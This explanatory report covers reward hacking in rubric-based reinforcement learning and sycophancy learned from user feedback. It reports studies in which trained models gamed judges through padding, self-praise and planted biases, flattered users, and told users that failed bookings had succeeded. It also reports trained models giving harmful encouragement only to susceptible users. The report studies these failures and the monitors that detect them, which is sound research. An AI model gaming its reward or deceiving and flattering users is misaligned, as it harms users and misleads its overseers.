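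To improve the rubrics, GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring answers and added or refined criteria to tell them apart. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until it added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met. Doing this with four pairs of strong answers raised accuracy on the stronger model's answers to 49.2%. Drawing the answers from a more varied set of models gave 47.9% but the best training results, so accuracy on top answers can't fully explain how well training works. In the health domain, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent was 21.7% with the original rubrics, 31.4% with the four pairs and 34.4% with the varied ones.

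In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics held their level for much longer before declining too. Part of the benefit may come from extra knowledge, since the refined rubrics drew on answers by stronger models. Imitating such answers alone gave a health win rate of 25.8%, better than training on the original rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the experiment measures how well a rubric can capture GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from those of patients or doctors.

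### When to expect each failure

False credit is most likely to spoil a training run when the judge is weak, when criteria are vague or combine several demands, and when training continues long after the real gains have ended. The policy must also sometimes write the kind of answer that the judge misjudges, because GRPO can't reinforce what never appears. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a policy produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems rather than applying rubrics, and the researchers had planted the flaws through earlier training because they were otherwise too rare. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)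 instead plants known biases in a rubric judge, in a test bed called CHERRL.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. This may be because GRPO gives a passing answer a higher adjusted score when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of eight, an answer that passes undeservedly scores about +2.6 if the other seven fail, but only about +0.4 if six of them pass. The router company should therefore be most suspicious of high scores on problems that its assistant could not solve before.

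An incomplete rubric can do harm no matter how good the judge is. The risk is greatest when most of the points are for including things, when extra length isn't penalised, and when the original answers are already short and accurate, because there is more to lose. A rubric can develop this problem gradually as criteria are added. The router company's first rubric gave 3 of its 10 points to avoiding a repeated error. Adding "lists next steps" and "says what to do if the fix fails", at 2 points each, reduced that share to 3 of 14.

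Criteria learned from dissatisfied users may be better balanced in this respect than criteria a language model writes from a question, because people complain about faults. SPUR's list for Copilot includes answers that are too long or generic, and a penalty for either would have counted against the padding in the Scale AI runs. But complaints would protect less against false claims, because users often don't notice them.

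## When satisfied users are the wrong aim

Users sometimes prefer an answer because of a claim they don't realise is false. An optimisation target can therefore fail even when its criteria correctly describe what satisfies users and the judge applies them without error.

Suppose some of the router company's customers own an old printer that can't join a network with modern encryption. The assistant can guide them through updating the printer's software, which takes twenty minutes and sometimes fails, or tell them to switch off the encryption, which takes a minute and nearly always works. In a randomised test, the second option would probably get more thumbs-up ratings and fewer repeated questions, so "the fix works at the first attempt" would count as a genuine cause of satisfaction. But switching off encryption lets anyone nearby join the customer's network. A few customers will be harmed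 months later, and hardly any of them will go back to the old conversation and change their rating.

Most users rate an answer soon after reading it. By then they can see whether it agrees with them, sounds confident and is well laid out, but usually not whether it is true, what it leaves out or what harm will follow. Let v be the part of an answer's quality that shows at once and h the part that shows later. If ratings follow v alone, selecting answers by their ratings raises v by Δ and changes h by about bΔ, where b is the slope of h on v across the generator's answers. Total quality then changes by about (1 + b)Δ. If b is zero, v rises and h stays the same. If b is below −1, h falls by more than v rises, so selecting the answers users rate highly leaves them worse off.

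### What people reward in an answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured which visible features people reward. (*Sycophancy* is researchers' word for telling users what they want to hear.) Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

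P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where σ is the logistic function, φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (about 72%).

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, which conflicts with their preference for agreement when the user is wrong. With invented weights of 0.24 for agreement and 0.16 for truthfulness, people would choose the more agreeable of two otherwise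 equal answers 56% of the time, and the more truthful one 54% of the time. If the more truthful answer contradicts the user and the other agrees, people would choose the more truthful one only 48% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also tested such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each false answer was the best of 4,096 drafts.

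Later work confirms the direction of the effect but makes it look less alarming. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim was sound. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

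| Dataset | All claims | User's factual claim is valid | User's moral or interpersonal claim is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. When the user's moral claim is invalid, the Anthropic data, which include the 2023 dataset, show only a small preference for agreement, while Chatbot Arena shows a large one. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users comparing answers to their own questions, whereas the Anthropic crowdworkers played the part of users and the Community Alignment annotators took part in a study of diverse values. A company that learns from its own customers most resembles Chatbot Arena, so the weak average may falsely reassure it. But the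 datasets also differ in topics and answers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the judges.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

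A new reward with a modest weight can make flattery score higher than correction if it favours agreement strongly enough. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.2 higher than a flattering answer, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.5w > 0.2(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.29. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives none. It also doesn't describe a training run without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery that reward caused.

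The account is clearer about why nobody stopped the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. It now calls this the wrong decision. For the router company, this means that a randomised test can show that a change pleases users and still be a poor reason to release it.

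### Training on heart reactions

Meta has published figures for a reward that also came directly from users, who can press and hold an answer in its chat app to leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users left hearts, so the reward model was an excellent evaluator by the usual standards.

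They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Two also used the heart reward, one with a weight of 0.1 and the other with 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
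| Helpfulness reward score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts (%) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Answers containing "bye" (%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Hearts are rare, at about one per 1,000 answers, so a 28% increase means 28 more per 100,000. Han and colleagues summarise the result as an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their own figures show the helpfulness score falling by 16% in that version. (The percentage itself means little, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero.)

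The trained versions were more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. With the larger weight, the assistant sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who had typed only gibberish. Ending conversations early may also raise the number of hearts per answer without pleasing more people, because it removes the ordinary answers in the middle that rarely get one.

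The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it penalised justified refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely reduced that penalty, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counter it. They learned what the heart model rewarded by reading answers and running a sentiment classifier, and they complain that this can't reveal finer changes. With a readable criterion such as "the answer ends with a warm farewell", they would have known before training what the model rewarded.

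### Learning which users to flatter

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. In each round, they had the model talk to the simulated users, then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

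The users had four kinds of conversation. Some told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. Others asked for a booking, which always failed because of an error only the assistant could see. A third group were undecided about a harmful act and asked for advice, and the rest asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The original model rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. After a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful acts, and agreed with extreme political views.

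In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The prompt described these users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, and the other 98% as independent. The trained model gave the susceptible users harmful encouragement and the others sound advice. It learned to do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. This is unsurprising, because such tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, and even a full point of harm to 2% of users changes an average by only 0.02.

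Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful often helped, but with bookings, the assistant stopped lying and began to discourage users from making the trip at all, which is harder to detect. A rubric with the criterion "makes no false claim about the booking" might well have the same effect.

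The experiments show what training will do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules the simulated users followed when giving ratings, and they describe the advice conversations as unrealistic. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, again with simulated users. They note that repeated training on real people would be costly and, for topics like these, possibly unethical.

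Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested whether ready-made models adapt to individual users, but did not train any of them on feedback. They gave 14 models messages with or without a one-paragraph profile of the imaginary user. Most of the claims in the messages needed some correction or qualification. A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase from a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Models like these already respond to the kind of cue that feedback training could build on.

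### Satisfaction now and later

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two randomised experiments in which people liked advice that may have harmed them. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either tended to take their side or did not. Those given the sycophantic AI were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

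Participants stated these intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The researchers also heard only one side of each conflict. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts similar to ones in which an online community had blamed the person asking, but some participants may have been in the right. People's views shifted even more in the other experiment, which used invented conflicts of this kind.

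Users don't necessarily want more flattery than they already get. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" one and two sycophantic ones on everyday tasks. On average, people were most satisfied with the ordinary assistant (4.41) and least satisfied with the objective one (3.76). On these results, a company that optimised for satisfaction would have little reason to add flattery, but good reason to avoid an assistant that corrected people more.

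In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with mistakes that users discover for themselves, but less with mistakes they never discover or harm outside the conversation. Measuring whether users return doesn't solve this either, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the AI that had misled them. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who left more on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

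*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI, others with a neutral or challenging one, and a control group with none. People normally prefer to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. The effect is small and seems to have come largely from feeling understood. Asking these users after three weeks how satisfied they were with the AI would miss the change, because it concerns their relationships with other people.

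Real conversations include harm that users don't notice and harm that they notice only later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, users had visibly come to believe something false, often an elaborate conspiracy that the assistant had endorsed. Most still believed it at the end, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. SPUR would count those thanks as satisfaction. In a further 0.018%, users had acted against their own values or wishes, for example by sending a partner or relative a Claude-drafted message that they later regretted. The researchers could identify these cases only because the users came back to say so, and they think both figures are probably underestimates.

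### Striking out "agrees with the user"

User feedback is still useful. OpenAI still holds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and nearly a fifth of the reasons for dissatisfaction in the WildFeedback study were factual errors. Complaints are probably a safer source of criteria than praise, since a user who reports a wrong menu name has usually looked for the menu. But some users complain because the model corrected them, and a company has to separate these complaints from the rest.

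The rubric that ARGO extracted from ordinary users' preferences rewards accepting the user's premise. Because the rubric is readable, a developer could delete that line before training. But such a line may appear under a harmless heading, and someone who read only the heading would miss it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as empathy and social harmony, with a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

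These rubrics also provide the most direct evidence on whether removing such criteria works. For each of 20 values, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised the value and another that favoured its opposite. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric, and another copy with a judge given no particular value to reward. They then measured how often the trained models agreed inappropriately.

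| Training judge | Inappropriate agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric emphasising the value | 39.9 |
| Neutral judge | 37.9 |
| Rubric favouring the opposite | 36.9 |

For all 20 values, the model trained to favour the value showed inappropriate agreement more often than the one trained to favour its opposite. The average difference grew from 1.1 points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped. The closest comparison to deleting a criterion is replacing the rubric that emphasises it with the neutral judge, which lowers the rate of inappropriate agreement by only two points. Most of the inappropriate agreement therefore has some other source, perhaps the original model or the neutral judge's preferences.

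Most developers may gain less than two points, because the researchers picked the 20 values most likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also used only one small model and replaced whole rubrics, so it doesn't show what happens when someone deletes a single line from one.

Experiments on choosing among drafts give some further support. Sharma and colleagues told the Claude 2 reward model to value accuracy and ignore the user's opinions and mistakes, then used it to choose among up to 32 drafts. Its choices were consistently less sycophantic than those it made without the instruction. But when they told the generator to be sycophantic, even a perfect evaluator choosing from 4,096 drafts ended up with a false answer for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions.

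Deleting the criterion also removes the credit for agreeing with users who are right. Replacing it with "corrects the user's claim if it is false" might be better, although this requires a judge that can identify false claims. Deleting or replacing the criterion could lower the company's satisfaction figures, as the low ratings for the objective assistant suggest. If the router company tells its assistant to stop recommending that customers switch off their encryption, thumbs-up ratings may well fall, but the company would have to keep the change anyway.

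## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A rubric built from customer complaints could give a top score to an answer that advises switching off a router's encryption, because customers who do so seldom complain about it. The company can test for this before training by having a language model deliberately write such an answer and checking whether it scores poorly on the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

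*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this test in a loop called RubricArmor. A language model writes a rubric for one question. An attacker, also a language model, then writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the user, and names the defect. A judge checks whether the answer gets full marks. A separate quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the defect is real and serious.

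If the attack succeeds, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the valid criteria remain. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change. In the router case, the attacker could meet the criterion "repeats no step that the user has already tried" by telling the user to move the router to another shelf. The repaired rubric might then require a step that could plausibly fix the fault the user described.

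On nine sets of paired answers with a known winner, rubrics written in one go ranked an average of 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy depends heavily on its attacker writing deliberately flawed answers that still meet the rubric. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but weren't deliberately bad. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

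Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Rubric written in one go | Best rival method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

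The lead over the best rival shrinks to 0.3 points for the strongest model. These figures also don't show whether reward hacking became rarer, since they include no comparison of the reward with an independent score during training. Yang and colleagues call their evidence on this point indirect. It consists of gains that remain after adjusting for length and formatting, and better results on medical questions with criteria written by physicians.

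These experiments used one language model as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so a defect that this model can't recognise will stay in the rubric. The attacker also has to produce a serious failure, and a correct answer that is three times too long would probably not count as one, even though padding caused much of the damage in the Scale AI runs.

### Making additions cost something

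Penalties for faults have to be large to discourage padding. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 10% chance of meeting one more criterion, worth 2 points, and a 5% chance of introducing a false claim. Without a penalty, it adds 0.2 points on average. The penalty for a false claim would have to exceed 4 points for the paragraph to lower the expected score, or 8 points if the judge notices only half of false claims. Most rubrics set penalties far below these levels.

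Large penalties make it safest for the assistant to commit to very little. For example, it can avoid naming the wrong light by never naming one. The company therefore needs to keep enough weight on solving the problem, and to check that a short, correct answer scores higher than a padded or evasive one.

The training method RIFL adds the same list of penalties for known tricks to every rubric. Yang and colleagues point out in *Rubric Dropout* that someone has to write those penalties, and that the list covers only tricks people have already seen. Mahmoud and colleagues list reweighting and targeted penalties as future experiments, so their results can't show whether either would restore the concision that training removed.

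Splitting compound criteria is an easier fix. More than a third of the false credits in the Scale AI study came from criteria with several parts, even though the judge had instructions to fail any answer that met only some of the parts. Separate criteria for naming the orange light and explaining what it means leave less room for this error than one criterion covering both. RubricArmor requires each criterion to check one thing and to state the facts the judge needs. This may be why its rubrics helped even GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on one benchmark rose from 63.4% to 71.5%.

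### Two judges on the same answers

Once training starts, the most direct way to detect reward hacking is to have a reference judge grade the same test answers as the training judge, as Yang and colleagues did in *Rubric Dropout*. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all criteria that the training judge passes but the reference judge rejects.

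Suppose a test has ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge passes eight, and the reference judge passes five, including one that the training judge rejected. The overclaim fraction is 40%, the opposite error is 10%, and the gap is the difference, 30 percentage points.

In the medical run, the gap between the training judge and the reference judge widened from 29 to 44 points. At step 600, the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria and the reference judge passed 48.7%. The overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge passed but the reference judge failed, was 41.5%. The opposite error occurred on only 2.5%, so nearly all the disagreement inflated the score. A developer can plot the gap to decide when to stop training, and sort the overclaimed criteria to find the ones that need rewording.

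The reference judge in this study graded only the periodic tests because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge per input token and 25 times as much per output token. Comparing the two judges' grades catches errors that only the training judge makes. It misses errors that both judges make, which can happen because some policies have learned to write answers that mislead stronger models too. It also misses any fault that the test's criteria don't mention.

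### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, told it to follow the criteria, and had it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. They then calculated how likely the policy was to write each answer with the rubric in view, and how likely it was to write the same answer without it. The gap is the average, over all 3,000 answers, of

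(log-probability per token, given the question alone) − (log-probability per token, given the question and the rubric).

The gap is normally negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. If the average log-probability per token is −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric asks for, even if the reward is still rising.

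In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at the last check or the one before it. In the medicine run with the weak judge, the gap and the reference score both peaked at step 250 of 475. Stopping there would have saved nearly half of the run, which used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half.

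Across policies of three sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap had a reference score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. The checkpoint chosen by training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below the best.

The router company could turn this into a stopping rule by computing the gap and saving a copy of the model every 25 steps. It would stop training when four checks in a row fail to beat the best result so far, then go back to the best copy. Mahmoud and colleagues located the peaks after training ended, so they did not test how often a rule applied during training would stop at a false peak.

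With the strong judges, the gap kept shrinking until the end, so the rule would not have stopped either run. Yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in those runs too. The gap measures how fully the policy has learned the rubric, so the company cannot use it to assess anything the rubric leaves out.

In a check on the method, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when its prompt included the rubric, about twice the weak-judge policy's best score without it. Those rubrics contain much of the answer to each question, so no developer could supply them for real users. But the router company's criteria are general enough to fit in a prompt, and the company should test how much they improve the untrained model's answers before it pays for training.

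### Planting a bias to test the alarms

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so it is hard to say whether an alarm went off in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets round this with CHERRL, a test bed whose judge has a known bias. The reward is

rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has a planted feature and 0 if not. Two copies of the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, supply the two parts. Training uses only the sum, but the researchers can follow each part separately.

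They trained Qwen3-4B with one of four planted preferences at a time: particular words (such as "empower", or a closing "feel free to ask"), polite or blessing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They tried each preference on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions. They defined hacking as starting when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the preferred feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common starting step.

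| Planted preference | Data | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

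The remaining two runs, with polite phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, showed no hacking.

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half those in a bad one. Within each dataset, the policy found features with higher ratios sooner. With three runs per dataset, a perfect order in both datasets would occur by chance about once in 36 times. The proposed explanation is that ordinary training spreads features that accompany good answers and suppresses those that don't. Even the highest ratios are close to 1, though, so the features found early had little association with quality.

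Features that were harder to write spread more slowly once discovered. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier, but the format still took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers.

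Self-praise was the last bias to be exploited and did the most harm. On HealthBench, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the one trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. Finding nothing suspicious in the first 400 steps would therefore not have ruled out later reward hacking. The harm also did not show up on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct model with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the one without a planted bias scored 8.5. The CHERRL researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has a similar bias.

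They also built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and counting, to detect when hacking began from training logs. The logs contained the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it appeared at several points in training, and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where hacking increased gradually and its start ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. The same language model in a general coding tool was off by 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, with or without access to the scores.

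The agent is cheap to try, at about five cents per run, but its false alarm rate is unknown because all six test runs contained hacking. It also had the whole log, whereas an alarm during training can't compare current answers with later ones. Sometimes the agent got the timing right but the diagnosis wrong. It described the polite phrases as padding with comments about the answer, which could send a developer looking for the wrong fault in the judge. A program can count planted words and phrases, but it may find no trace of hacking when the judge gives credit for something the answer never said.

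People can search logs in the same way, by counting a suspected shortcut at widely spaced checkpoints and then looking closely at the stretch where the count rises. An early version of the agent compared only the beginning and end of a run, and put the start of hacking at step 631 instead of 116.

### Changing which criteria count

A model gains most from a shortcut when the reward uses the same criteria at every step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore removes a random share f of the criteria from the reward at each step, always leaving at least three. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades each answer on the full rubric, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

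For a given answer, let δₖ be its result on criterion k (1 or 0) minus the group's average result. If the program drops each criterion independently, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO rescales the scores, has an average of (1 − f) Σ wₖδₖ and a variance of

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ².

Suppose half the answers in a group meet each criterion. One answer leads by 2 points because it meets a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by 2 points because it meets four criteria with weight 1 each. Randomly dropping half the criteria reduces both leads to 1 point on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first answer and only 0.5 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from answers whose lead comes from one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

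The table shows the reference judge's scores for Qwen3-8B in percent. The "Late" scores and the overclaim fraction are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Medicine, overclaim | Science, peak | Science, late | Science, overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
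| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mainly helps when training goes on too long. In medicine, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked about as well as using dropout. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout reduced training reward only negligibly, but in medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria made the score late in training slightly lower than with ordinary training.

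The medical gains may also be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they twice trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, and a single run without dropout scored 23.2. The difference between the two runs with identical settings is larger than the medical gain in the table. The gains of six or seven points in science are more convincing.

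Dropping criteria individually works badly when several mean the same thing. If the router rubric contains "lists next steps" and "says what to do if the fix fails", dropping each with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which would remove this pair half the time. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it beat ordinary dropout by 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine. With the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, the published advantage is 2.8 points, but the earlier pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1.

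POW3R, which concentrates the reward by giving extra weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, did worse than ordinary training on both late medical score (27.0) and overclaim fraction (42.2%). Yang and colleagues used a simplified version, so the full method might do better.

The company can also replace criteria as the policy changes. Online Rubrics Elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the policy's answers with reference answers and derives new criteria from the differences. If the assistant began to recommend moving the router to another shelf, this comparison could produce a criterion that penalises steps that can't affect the fault. DynamicRubric writes a new rubric for every group of answers.

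*Rubric Armor* points out that renewing the criteria can catch tricks nobody foresaw, but only after the policy has started using them. Renewal also needs extra model calls during training, and a bad new criterion could do harm before anyone reads it. The reward curve becomes harder to interpret, because a score of 0.8 at step 500 no longer means what it meant at step 100. A fixed test with a reference judge is therefore even more important for a company that renews its criteria.

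### Paying for better judges

Dropout does not correct the judge's errors. In the Scale AI study, the most effective remedy for these errors was a stronger judge, which reduced the fall in overall medical quality from about 2.3 points on the seven-point scale to about 1. Mahmoud and colleagues had compared several candidate judges with their reference judges before choosing one. The table gives the percentage of all criteria that each candidate wrongly passed.

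| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 |

GPT-OSS-20B does almost as well as a model six times its size, while Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passes about a third of all criteria. The router company should therefore run this comparison on its own questions instead of choosing a judge by size. These rates come from the untrained model's answers, and a policy may learn to write answers that a judge grades less accurately.

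An *ensemble* combines several evaluators. Researchers have tried ensembles of reward models, which require training and running several models instead of one. Eisenstein and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that these ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

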